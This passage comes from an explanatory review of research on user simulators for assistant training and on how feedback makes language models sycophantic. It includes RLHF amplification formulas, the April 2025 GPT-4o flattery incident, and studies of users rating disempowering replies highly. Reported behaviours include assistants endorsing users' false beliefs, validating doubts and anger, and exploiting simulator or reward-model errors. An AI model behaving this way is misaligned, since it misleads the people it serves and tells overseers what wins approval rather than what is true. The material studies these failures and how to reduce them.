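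| Fine-tuned simulator | 68.4% | 61.5% | 58.1% | 82.8 |
| Stored real conversations | 67.9% | 61.0% | Not tested | 80.9 |

In direct comparisons, the assistant trained with real openings beat the basic assistant 55.2% of the time. Adding varied styles to the real openings made no clear difference (51.0%, with a margin of 2.8 points). The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the assistant trained with real openings 60.0% of the time. Real opening requests therefore help, and so does a simulator that has learned how real users continue.

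The simulator's advantage over basic role-playing was largest in creative writing, role-play and editing, where it was 10 to 13 percentage points on checklist items. It had no clear advantage in maths or coding, where success depends more on finding a correct answer than on working out what someone wants. Writing a letter to an employer is much closer to the tasks where the simulator helped.

WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator somewhat, because its conversations come from the same service as the simulator's training data. The human study doesn't have this problem, and its results also support the fine-tuned simulator.

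### Bigger simulators and unfamiliar ones

Larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants, but a stronger role-playing model didn't clearly help. When Suh and colleagues rebuilt their most elaborate role-playing simulator with a stronger model of 32 billion parameters, the assistant's improvement wasn't statistically significant. Assistants trained against fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of checklist items, and the last won 75.0% of its comparisons with the untrained assistant. This is probably because a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a person, while a larger fine-tuned model predicts real users' messages more accurately.

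Suh and colleagues also tested each trained assistant with simulators it hadn't trained with. They compared an assistant trained on the basic role-playing simulator with one trained on the fine-tuned simulator. When both talked to the basic simulator, the first scored 88.5 out of 100 and the second 88.7, so a developer who tested only with that simulator would have thought them equally good. When both talked to the fine-tuned simulator, the first scored 72.9 and the second 82.5.

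The table's last column uses another simulator, fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer ChatGPT models. No assistant had trained with it, and the ranking was much the same. A developer can therefore catch some failures by testing an assistant with unfamiliar simulators before recruiting any people.

More recent work passes this kind of test. *MIMESIS* trained some agents with a simulator built from human conversations and others with GPT-5.5 playing the user. Across eight environments, the agents trained with the purpose-built simulator did better with all nine simulators that neither group had trained with. This is good evidence that they hadn't merely learned one simulator's quirks, but it doesn't show that people would prefer them.

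### Stored conversations did about as well

In an appendix, Suh and colleagues trained an assistant without a simulator. They took real WildChat conversations, stopped each one after a user's message, and had the assistant write the next reply. The same judges scored the reply with the same rubric. On WildBench, the resulting assistant beat all three assistants trained with role-playing simulators, winning 57.3% to 63.0% of comparisons. It won 49.3% against the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, effectively a tie.

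WildBench suits training on stored conversations because it also scores a single reply to a fixed conversation, so it can't reward an assistant for asking a question that leads to a better letter three messages later. When Suh and colleagues tested whole conversations with five simulators, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the stored-conversation assistant with all five, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. That may reflect a real benefit of practising longer exchanges, but they didn't test the stored-conversation assistant with people.

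Both methods also draw on the same human conversations, which one uses directly and the other uses to build a simulator that generates more. The appendix is therefore better evidence for the value of real conversations than for that of simulation. It doesn't show how either method compares with live contact, because no assistant in the study trained with live people.

### CollabLLM's gains with a role-playing simulator

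Another study did find that training against a role-playing simulator helped real users. In *CollabLLM* (2025), Wu, Galley and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to consider how a reply would affect the rest of a conversation. GPT-4o-mini played the user for a few more turns after each possible reply, and the reward combined task success with how engaging the resulting conversation was, minus a penalty for length. Among 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, this training raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut time spent by 10.4%.

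Suh and colleagues reused CollabLLM's simulated-user instructions and helpfulness rubric, and they based their human study on its protocol, so these elements probably don't explain why the results differ.

How people gave their judgments may matter more. CollabLLM's participants worked with one assistant throughout, then rated the document and the experience, whereas Suh and colleagues' participants chose between two replies at every turn. Choosing turn by turn, like an annotator's comparison of single replies, can favour a passable letter over a useful question, and so miss the long-term benefits that CollabLLM was trained for.

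The reward differed too. CollabLLM's penalty for length could save people time even if the simulated users were unrealistic, because a model can learn to write less without a perfect imitation of a person. Its training also included document writing, the task its participants later did, whereas Suh and colleagues' assistants were trained on WildChat users' requests. Suh and colleagues' confidence interval for basic role-playing also includes a gain of a few points.

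Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. Together, the two studies suggest that a role-playing simulator can teach useful habits when the reward is well designed, but that developers can't assume the gains will carry over to people. CollabLLM didn't compare its simulator with a fine-tuned one, so its result is compatible with the finding that a more realistic simulator would have worked better.

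### Replacing the customer with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people to see how closely the simulators resemble them. It uses τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customers' requests about flights and shop orders. A language model normally plays the customer, but here the people also played that role, on the same 165 tasks and with the same agent.

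Their index has six parts, each out of 100. Four compare behaviour: communication style (D₁), how much information the user gives and when (D₂), how the user handles uncertainty and questions (D₃), and reactions when things go wrong (D₄). Each of these averages several measures, and each measure uses this formula:

$$\text{Dice} = 100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

Here *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* is the human rate. GPT-4o used polite phrases in 49.0% of its messages and people used them in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7.

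The other two parts concern results. Calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success rate with the simulator and with people, across tasks of different difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of a conversation match human ratings. The index is a simple average:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
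|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 31.5 | 30.8 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 84.4 | 50.8 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to problems | 93.5 | 87.6 | 72.4 | 80.0 |
| Calibration, 100(1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.4 | 86.0 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 | 73.7 | 67.4 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **71.2** | **62.0** |

People score 92.7 because different groups of participants don't match each other exactly. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, at 76.0.

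In one retail task, a person who was asked for a name and postcode typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273" and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, gave the same details in full sentences, explained that it didn't have the order number, thanked the agent, and finished in three turns. When the agent made mistakes, people became curt or complained, while simulators tended to apologise and suggest something else. As a result, most general-purpose simulators made the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of human customers and with up to 77.8% of simulated ones.

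Simulators also rate the experience more favorably than people do. GPT-5.1 rated the agent much more human-like than participants did and gave higher ratings for willingness to use it again, although it rated task success slightly lower. An assistant trained on such ratings could learn that a stilted manner doesn't lower its score.

Checking the outcome automatically is only a partial remedy. τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the expected one. In 70.6% of the conversations that this check marked as failures, participants thought the agent had succeeded. Some of that disagreement may come from known faults in the benchmark's tasks.

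Zhou and colleagues tried to fix one simulator, GPT-5-mini, by instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. It became less polite and revealed less at the start, but it expressed too much uncertainty, and its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The trial covered only 50 tasks, so it doesn't rule out that other instructions would work better.

The human benchmark is also imperfect, because participants were paid to play customers with assigned problems. A real customer who will lose money if the refund fails may behave differently. The behavioural measures also rely largely on word lists and text patterns, so they detect annoyed language better than actual annoyance.

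### How a low-scoring simulator can be a good training partner

UserLM-8b's 62.0 looks hard to reconcile with Suh and colleagues' results, since their better assistant trained against the same kind of simulator. But their simulator was larger, started from a different base model and was used for open-ended chat, which is also what it had been trained on.

τ-bench needs a different skill. The simulator has to follow long instructions and keep names, order numbers and conditions straight, and WildChat contains little of this. UserLM-8b packed nearly twice as many identifying details into each message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Its information score alone accounts for about 6 of the 14 points between it and DeepSeek-V3.1. Zhou and colleagues attribute its difficulties to weak instruction-following, and Suh and colleagues expected their own simulator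 to struggle on τ-bench for the same reason.

In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) found a very different ranking on ordinary coding and writing conversations. They had a language model describe how each user made requests, gave context and responded, then grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters. A simulator does well if its conversations fall into the clusters in the same proportions as real users'. This penalises a simulator both for behaviour that people rarely show and for missing behaviour that they do show.

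For writing, UserLM-8b came closest to real users of 24 simulators, with a divergence of 0.411, where 0 is a perfect match. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.466. Two sets of real users differed by only 0.020, so even the best simulator was far from human. UserLM-8b had an unfair advantage because its training data overlaps the test data. But another fine-tuned simulator, HumanLM-opinion, practically tied for first place on coding despite scoring only 46.9 on Zhou and colleagues' index, so a simulator's realism evidently depends on the kind of conversation.

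Mehri and colleagues also found that most simulators behave alike, and that combining two with different strengths matches real users more closely than using either alone. This is an easy improvement for a developer with several imperfect simulators, though it can't supply behaviour that none of them shows.

A simulated user can be harder to help without being more realistic. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score on coding and maths tasks fell from 74.6% when GPT-4o simulated the user to 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They take the lower figure as the better estimate of how the assistant would do with people. But UserLM-8b revealed only about 76% of the information in its instructions, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o. It also added its own demands far more often, in one case requiring that a function be called "rabbit". Without results from human users on the same tasks, it's hard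 to know how much of the fall comes from realistic vagueness and how much from the simulator failing to follow its instructions.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) trains a simulator to balance the two goals in its title. It first fine-tunes a model on users' messages, then uses reinforcement learning to keep it on task without losing the natural style. *MIMESIS* also adds reinforcement learning after training on human conversations, and its simulator outscored leading general-purpose models on a version of Zhou and colleagues' index. A simulator fine-tuned on real messages therefore need not score low on τ-bench, but fine-tuning alone may not be enough.

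### Which people the simulator resembles

An average match can hide large differences between groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose tasks so that the agent's average success rate with simulated users was 50%. With American participants it was 45.2%, which seems close.

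Among the Americans, however, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the team accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, where the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

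The simulator also predicted the agent's success less accurately for some groups than for others. Seshadri and colleagues measured the gap between the agent's success rates with people and with simulated users at each level of difficulty, then averaged the gaps. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the average gap was 13.0 points for Standard American English speakers, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates didn't differ significantly between countries, so the evidence is stronger for a dialect effect than for a national one.

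Part of each gap arises because the team sorted tasks by how many of five simulated runs had succeeded. A task with no successes in five runs can only look easier when people try it. This sorting can't explain the difference between dialects, because every group did tasks from the same set.

The reasons for failure also differed between real and simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with each. The user caused the problem in 62.2% of the conversations with real people, often through a misunderstanding or a request only partly carried out. With simulated users, the agent was at fault more often than the user. A developer who relied on the simulator would work on the agent's execution and might overlook users' misunderstandings.

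An assistant trained with simulated users may get plenty of practice with some people's way of asking and little with others'. If the woman writes in a dialect the simulator rarely produces, the assistant may do worse for her without any sign of it in its training scores. Real data can have gaps too. Suh and colleagues used only English conversations, and a log can underrepresent people who seldom use chatbots.

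### Meeting a bad assistant

A simulator also has to work when the assistant changes during training. Google researchers tested this in *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) by having participants shop for clothes with either a helpful agent or one designed to misread their requests and return poor search results. They collected more than 4,000 conversations and asked participants how satisfied or frustrated they had been at each turn.

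The researchers then built three simulators: one from instructions alone, one that looked up similar human conversations, and one fine-tuned on the transcripts. To test how well the last two could adapt to an unfamiliar agent, the researchers gave them data only from conversations with the helpful agent. With the bad agent, the simulator built from instructions stayed polite and patient, while the other two showed more frustration and rejected more suggestions, as people had.

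This is among the best evidence that a simulator can learn something about people beyond the exact situations in its data. But a trained detector still identified nearly all the simulated conversations as artificial. Meshi and Goldman say that nobody yet knows how realistic a simulator has to be to train a good assistant, and recommend training one from scratch and testing it with people.

Simulators may do worse at predicting whom people believe. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, had language models decide whether to rely on an AI's answer or look the question up. In the human study they were replicating, people relied on 83% to 90% of confidently worded answers, depending on the subject, and on 6% to 15% of hesitant ones. One small model never relied on the AI, while another relied on most answers, even hesitant ones. The model that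 came closest to the human results was still off by an average of 22.5 percentage points.

These were open models of up to 72 billion parameters, so the strongest current models may do better. But an assistant trained with simulated users who trust everything or nothing would get poor practice at expressing confidence in a way that helps people decide.

### What simulators still need from people

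Simulators can provide a great deal of practice cheaply, repeat a test exactly, and expose an unfinished model's mistakes before they harm anyone. They also let developers create situations on demand. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) withholds parts of a request so that an assistant has to learn what to ask, then evaluates the assistant with real users on the quality of the result and the effort it required of them. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar division, with simulators used for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

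Simulated users are less reliable at representing what a particular person wants, how much she will explain, and when she will lose patience. Naous and colleagues say that developers still need to work with experts in fields such as law and science, and with specific groups of users, to learn the subtler ways they differ from the general public. Messages also leave out a lot. If the woman closes the window without saying anything, a simulator trained on her messages learns that she left, but not whether she was pleased with the letter or had given up.

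*MIMESIS* tries to fill this gap with ThoughtTrace, a dataset in which people reported why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. Its simulator learned to write a private thought before each message. The team also used the data to identify 13 user habits that simulators tend to miss, such as judging replies by unstated criteria. Both the simulator and the list of habits still depended on reports from real people.

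Even a good fine-tuned simulator can go out of date. Suh and colleagues trained theirs on conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. As the new assistant changes, it writes replies unlike those the users saw, and the simulator has to extrapolate how people would respond. The assistant may then learn to exploit the simulator's errors, much as it can exploit a reward model outside the range of that model's training data.

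Suh and colleagues suggest starting each simulated conversation partway through a real one and running it for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. But shorter conversations give the assistant less practice at asking questions that become useful later. They also suggest releasing the improved assistant from time to time, collecting new conversations and retraining the simulator on them. That would require some of the human data collection that simulation was supposed to avoid, though people would take part between rounds of training and wouldn't have to talk to every version of the model.

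## Which sources of feedback make models flatter people

Suppose the woman who wants a four-day week tells the assistant, "My boss has to agree to this by law, so keep it short." She is wrong, because where she lives an employer only has to consider the request. A good assistant would tell her this before drafting anything. If a sycophantic assistant instead wrote a short letter insisting that her boss must agree, she might be delighted with it.

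Sycophancy has two common explanations, which lead to opposite advice about contact with users. The first is that models learn it from annotators, who read a reply briefly and never have to use it, so they reward what sounds agreeable. On this view, developers should let real users correct the annotators' judgments. The second is that models learn it from users' own approval, because someone who holds a false belief is unlikely to reward a model for challenging it. The evidence mostly supports the second explanation when people give feedback before they discover the mistake, but contact with users can help when they discover it first.

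### Early evidence from annotators

The first substantial evidence was about feedback from paid annotators. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and others found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. They also examined HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of comparisons by crowdworkers. Shapira and colleagues report that the crowdworkers were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, even after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues report in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) that optimising Claude 2 more strongly against a preference model increased some, but not all, sycophantic features.

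These results suggest that models learn annotators' preference for agreement. But the results don't explain how a slight preference among annotators could become a strong tendency in a model, or why training sometimes makes a model less sycophantic.

### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira and colleagues answer this with a theorem about RLHF. Let *g* be 1 if a reply endorses a false belief in the request and 0 if it doesn't. Let *r* be the reward and β the strength of optimisation, the inverse of the weight on the KL penalty, so that ideal training reweights the starting model's replies by exp(β*r*). The rate of agreement with false beliefs then changes by

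$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big(g,\ e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether training makes agreement more or less common. Agreement becomes more common if the starting model's agreeing replies tend to be among its high-reward replies. This can happen even if nobody deliberately rewards agreement, for example when annotators prefer short letters and letters that skip the legal correction are shorter.

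The result is easier to use as a statement about odds. Let *p* be the share of the starting model's replies that agree. Let *m*₁ be the average of exp(β*r*) over agreeing replies and *m*₀ the average over correcting ones. After training,

$$\text{odds of agreeing}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Now suppose annotators prefer the agreeing letter to the correcting one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in reward is

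$$\log\frac{0.62}{0.38}\approx 0.49$$

If the starting model agrees 30% of the time and the optimisation strength is 2, the odds become

$$\frac{0.30}{0.70}\times e^{2\times 0.49}\approx 0.43\times 2.66\approx 1.14$$

which is a rate of about 53%. Nearly four in ten of the annotators' choices went against the agreeing letter, but the model now writes it more than half the time. At strength 10, which corresponds to a KL weight of 0.1, it would write it about 98% of the time.

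How much a model changes also depends on how it behaved before training. If it endorsed the false belief in one reply in a thousand, multiplying the odds by 2.66 raises the rate to about 0.27%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training has almost nothing to amplify in a model that stays confident of the facts whatever the user believes.

The example gives every agreeing letter the same reward. In practice, rewards vary, and the effect of strong optimisation depends heavily on the highest-scoring replies. Suppose agreeing letters all earn 1 point, while nine in ten corrections earn 0 and the tenth, which is unusually tactful, earns 5. Corrections then average only 0.5 points, so gentle optimisation favours agreement. At a strength of 0.1, the rate of agreement rises from 30% to about 31%. At a strength of 1, it falls to about 7%, because strong optimisation heavily favours the tactful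 corrections. A developer who knows only the average rewards can therefore wrongly predict whether optimisation will make agreement more or less common.

### Which comparisons matter

The reward comes from people's comparisons, and Shapira and colleagues identify which of them create the tilt. A comparison between two letters that both accept the woman's claim gives no direct information about whether annotators like agreement. Only mixed pairs do, where one reply agrees and the other corrects. For each request *x*, the paper defines a bias statistic that averages over those pairs:

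$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P_x(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}{1-P_x(y_1\text{ beats }y_0)}\right]$$

Here *y*₁ is an agreeing reply and *y*₀ a correcting one, each drawn from the starting model. If the Bradley-Terry model describes people's choices correctly, *B* equals the average reward gap. If it describes them only roughly, the gap is still positive as long as *B* is positive and large enough compared with the error.

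Agreeing letters can win most comparisons without having a higher average reward than corrections, because the logarithm weights near-certain losses heavily. Suppose nine in ten agreeing letters beat a correction 62% of the time, and the tenth is so reckless that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing letters then win about 56% of comparisons overall, but *B* is 0.9 × 0.49 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.02, so the average reward is very slightly higher for corrections. This gives developers a reason to include some seriously bad agreeing replies among the pairs that people judge.

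### A penalty that cancels the effect

The odds formula also shows how to stop the amplification. Suppose a developer subtracts λ from the reward of every reply that endorses a false belief. This multiplies *m*₁ by exp(−βλ), so the odds after training become

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times e^{-\beta\lambda}\,\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

They equal the starting odds when the last two factors multiply to 1, which gives

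$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If *m*₁ is smaller than *m*₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. In the example with a constant reward gap, *m*₁/*m*₀ is exp(0.49β), so λ is 0.49 at any optimisation strength. The penalty removes the annotators' bonus for agreement, and the rate stays at 30%.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, this correction produces the one with the lowest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF result. The penalty lowers the reward for all agreeing replies by the same amount, so the model keeps what annotators taught it about tone or layout, both among replies that agree and among those that don't.

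The penalty leaves the original 30% in place, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. Here the detector would have to check replies against the employment law of the right country and catch a letter that never mentions the law but is written as if the employer had no choice. Training against an imperfect detector rewards the kinds of agreement it misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their minimal penalty, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when selecting among a model's replies.

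### How often rewards favour agreement

To measure how common the tilt toward agreement is, Shapira and colleagues added pressure from a user to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the assistant's first answer with "Are you sure?" A model then wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and all trained on human comparisons, scored the replies.

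Replies that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models, so the larger ones were no better. Corrections scored higher on the other 60% to 70%, so training on human comparisons had usually led these reward models to reward truth over agreement on factual questions.

The measurement may also reflect differences in style. The team instructed a model to support the user for the agreeing replies and to put accuracy first for the correcting ones. The supportive replies may have been warmer or more confident, and the team didn't control for this or for length. The reward models are also small compared with those leading companies use.

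A second test examined what happens under pressure. In best-of-*N* selection, a model writes *N* replies and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a larger *N* means stronger optimisation without any training. The paper proves a similar formula for this method:

$$\mathbb{E}_{N}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[g]=N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big(g,\ U^{N-1}\big)$$

where *U* is the share of the model's replies that score no higher than the one in question. On prompts where the reward had favoured agreement, sycophancy increased with *N*. On the others, it decreased. The prompts had been sorted using replies from a different model, so the tilt wasn't just a quirk of one model's writing. But the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winners, which makes the result less surprising than it might look. In a separate comparison, a version of the model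 that had gone through RLHF was more sycophantic than the version before it.

### People who judge replies to their own requests

The theory so far applies to any judge, but Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that some judges favour agreement more than others. An annotator may prefer the agreeing reply because it seems kinder, even while knowing that the user is wrong, or because the annotator shares the user's mistake. If shared mistakes cause much of the bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the request also judges the replies. Shapira and colleagues call this author-coupled labelling, and they expect it to produce more sycophantic reward models and assistants than independent labelling would.

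As an invented example of how large the difference could be, suppose a fifth of annotators believe that employers must grant four-day weeks. Those who believe it choose the agreeing letter 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. Independent annotators then choose it 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. People who wrote such a request all hold the belief, so they choose it 80% of the time. If the model starts with a 30% rate of agreement and the optimisation strength is 2, training on the independent judgements lowers the rate to about 27%, and training on the request writers' judgements raises it to about 87%.

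This matters for live feedback because in a live loop the judge is always the person who made the request. If the conjecture is right, waiting longer to train on the feedback won't help, since a thumbs-up stored for six months still comes from someone who liked being agreed with. Asking someone else to judge would help, but the person who made the request knows things that no independent judge does. The woman, for example, is the best judge of whether the assistant should mention her illness, even though she is a poor judge of whether it has the law right.

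Shapira and colleagues don't test the conjecture. The closest evidence comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who measured how much people favoured agreement in three preference datasets. They used a language model to identify the claims in each request, rate how well supported those claims were, and rate how much each reply agreed with them, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The model also labelled agreement as inappropriate when the claim needed correcting.

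| Dataset | Who wrote the requests | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Only the preferred reply agrees inappropriately | Only the rejected reply does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | The crowdworkers who judged the replies | 35.5% | 24.9% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | The users who judged the replies | 28.4% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | The researchers at first, then the annotators | 15.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

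Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak, and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, as when a user's factual claim is correct. They think this counts against the simple explanation that human feedback teaches models to flatter people, but they allow that a dataset full of valid claims might teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

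The figures for inappropriate agreement look small partly because in over 80% of pairs both replies agreed inappropriately or neither did, and those pairs don't bias the reward. In the pairs that differ, people chose the inappropriately agreeing reply about 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. In the earlier worked example, those preferences would raise a model's rate of agreement from 30% to about 45%, 40% and 31%. This is only a rough illustration, because it pools all the requests, while the bias statistic applies to each request separately. But it shows that a weak preference in the data can still matter after training.

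The pattern fits the conjecture, since the bias is larger in the two datasets where everyone judged replies to their own requests, but the datasets also differ in many other ways. Community Alignment contains more requests about morality and how people see themselves. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, its 3,603 paid annotators lived in five countries, and their instructions encouraged them to discuss their values with the model. Authorship also can't explain the differences between Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. On false claims about moral or personal matters, the preference for more agreeable replies was 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF.

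The measurements are noisy too. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other language models as graders, any two graders picked the same reply as more agreeable only 54% to 61% of the time. Still, every dataset showed a preference for agreement under all three graders, and Community Alignment always showed the smallest.

Community Alignment could support a better test of the effect of authorship, because the same annotators judged replies to supplied requests first and then replies to requests they wrote themselves. Comparing the two stages for equally well-supported claims would hold the annotators constant. The order and topics would still differ, but this would isolate authorship much better than comparing datasets from different platforms.

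Users' preference for agreeable replies also depends on how they ask. In Chatbot Arena, users who made a correct claim preferred the more agreeable reply by 21.8 points when they seemed closed to disagreement and by 13.4 when they seemed open to it. Users who made a false claim but invited criticism preferred the less agreeable reply by 3.5 points. A user who writes "Is it true that my boss has to agree?" may therefore judge a correction well, even though she wrote the request herself.

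Some of what looks like sycophancy in preference data is tact. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares preferred and rejected replies to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred replies contained significantly more emotional validation and indirect language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's framing. Someone asking for advice might like to hear that wanting a rest is reasonable without wanting the assistant to endorse her view of the law. But a reward model may not distinguish validation from endorsement as well as she does.

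### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of flattery in a deployed model involved users' ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

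OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

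The amplification theorem suggests how separately harmless changes could together make a model more sycophantic. Suppose the combined reward is 0.3 points higher for correcting a user than for agreeing. Adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings shifts the reward 0.2 points towards agreement, and another change does the same. With either change alone, correction still earns 0.1 points more, so training reduces sycophancy, but more slowly. With both, agreement earns 0.1 points more, and training starts to increase sycophancy. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the weights or measured how much each change contributed, and it called its own explanation an early assessment.

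OpenAI's checks missed the problem for different reasons. Its offline tests covered skills such as maths and coding as well as general chat and personality, and the results looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. However, that trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on those measures.

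Some expert testers had told OpenAI the model felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. The company released the update anyway because users had responded well to it, a decision it later called wrong. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before releases and block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

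Contact with users also helped reveal the mistake. OpenAI spent the two days after the release monitoring how people used the model and what they said about it, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day. Users' feedback was useful here because people at OpenAI read and interpreted it, whereas it had been misleading when it went into a reward or an average.

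The case is strong evidence that adding users' approval to training can be risky. It is weaker evidence about live loops, where a model is updated every few hours from reactions to its latest version, because OpenAI doesn't describe training this way. Ratings may still be useful, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Meta reached a similar view of its own users' reactions, after its predictors of thumbs-up ratings learned to give higher scores to the thanks and flattery that often end a conversation.

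### Ratings of conversations that could harm judgement

Anthropic's evidence comes from ratings of Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could disempower people by distorting their beliefs, values or actions. In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or called a partner "toxic" after hearing only the user's account.

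Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the severe problems, and it appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. To study approval, the team used a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Under 10% of these showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Users tended to rate such conversations more highly than usual, across subjects and for all three kinds of distortion.

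The ratings were different when there were signs that harm had actually happened. The share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average when users had acted against their own values or taken on someone else's value judgement, and these users often expressed regret. The share was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief.

This difference helps explain when contact corrects a model. The woman who sends an insistent letter and gets a cold reply from her boss can come back and give the letter a thumbs-down, but the woman who still believes the law is on her side has no reason to. Users' approval is therefore least reliable about errors they share with the model, as the conjecture about authors would predict. Their approval is more informative when they know the outcome, as Liang and colleagues found with their shoppers.

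The ratings are limited evidence. Each one applied to a whole conversation, so we can't tell which reply prompted it or how the user would have rated a more challenging reply. People who leave ratings may not be typical users. The model that classified the conversations also made mistakes, and some of what it flagged was users willingly deferring to Claude, such as by asking it to make a decision, which isn't flattery and which they may reasonably want.

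Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, would favour disempowering replies. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that might draw out such replies, and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the team used the preference model for best-of-*N* selection among them. Stronger selection did not much change the rate of disempowering replies.

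This evidence suggests that the preference model was less biased towards disempowering replies than users' ratings appeared to be, though it didn't discourage them either. The test can't show that independent annotators are better judges than users, because Sharma and colleagues don't say whose judgements went into the preference model. The prompts were also artificial, and the grader sometimes classified nearly identical replies differently. The two sources are also hard to compare, because the ratings describe whole conversations with ordinary users, while the preference model compared single replies to difficult prompts.

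### Whether AI judges do better

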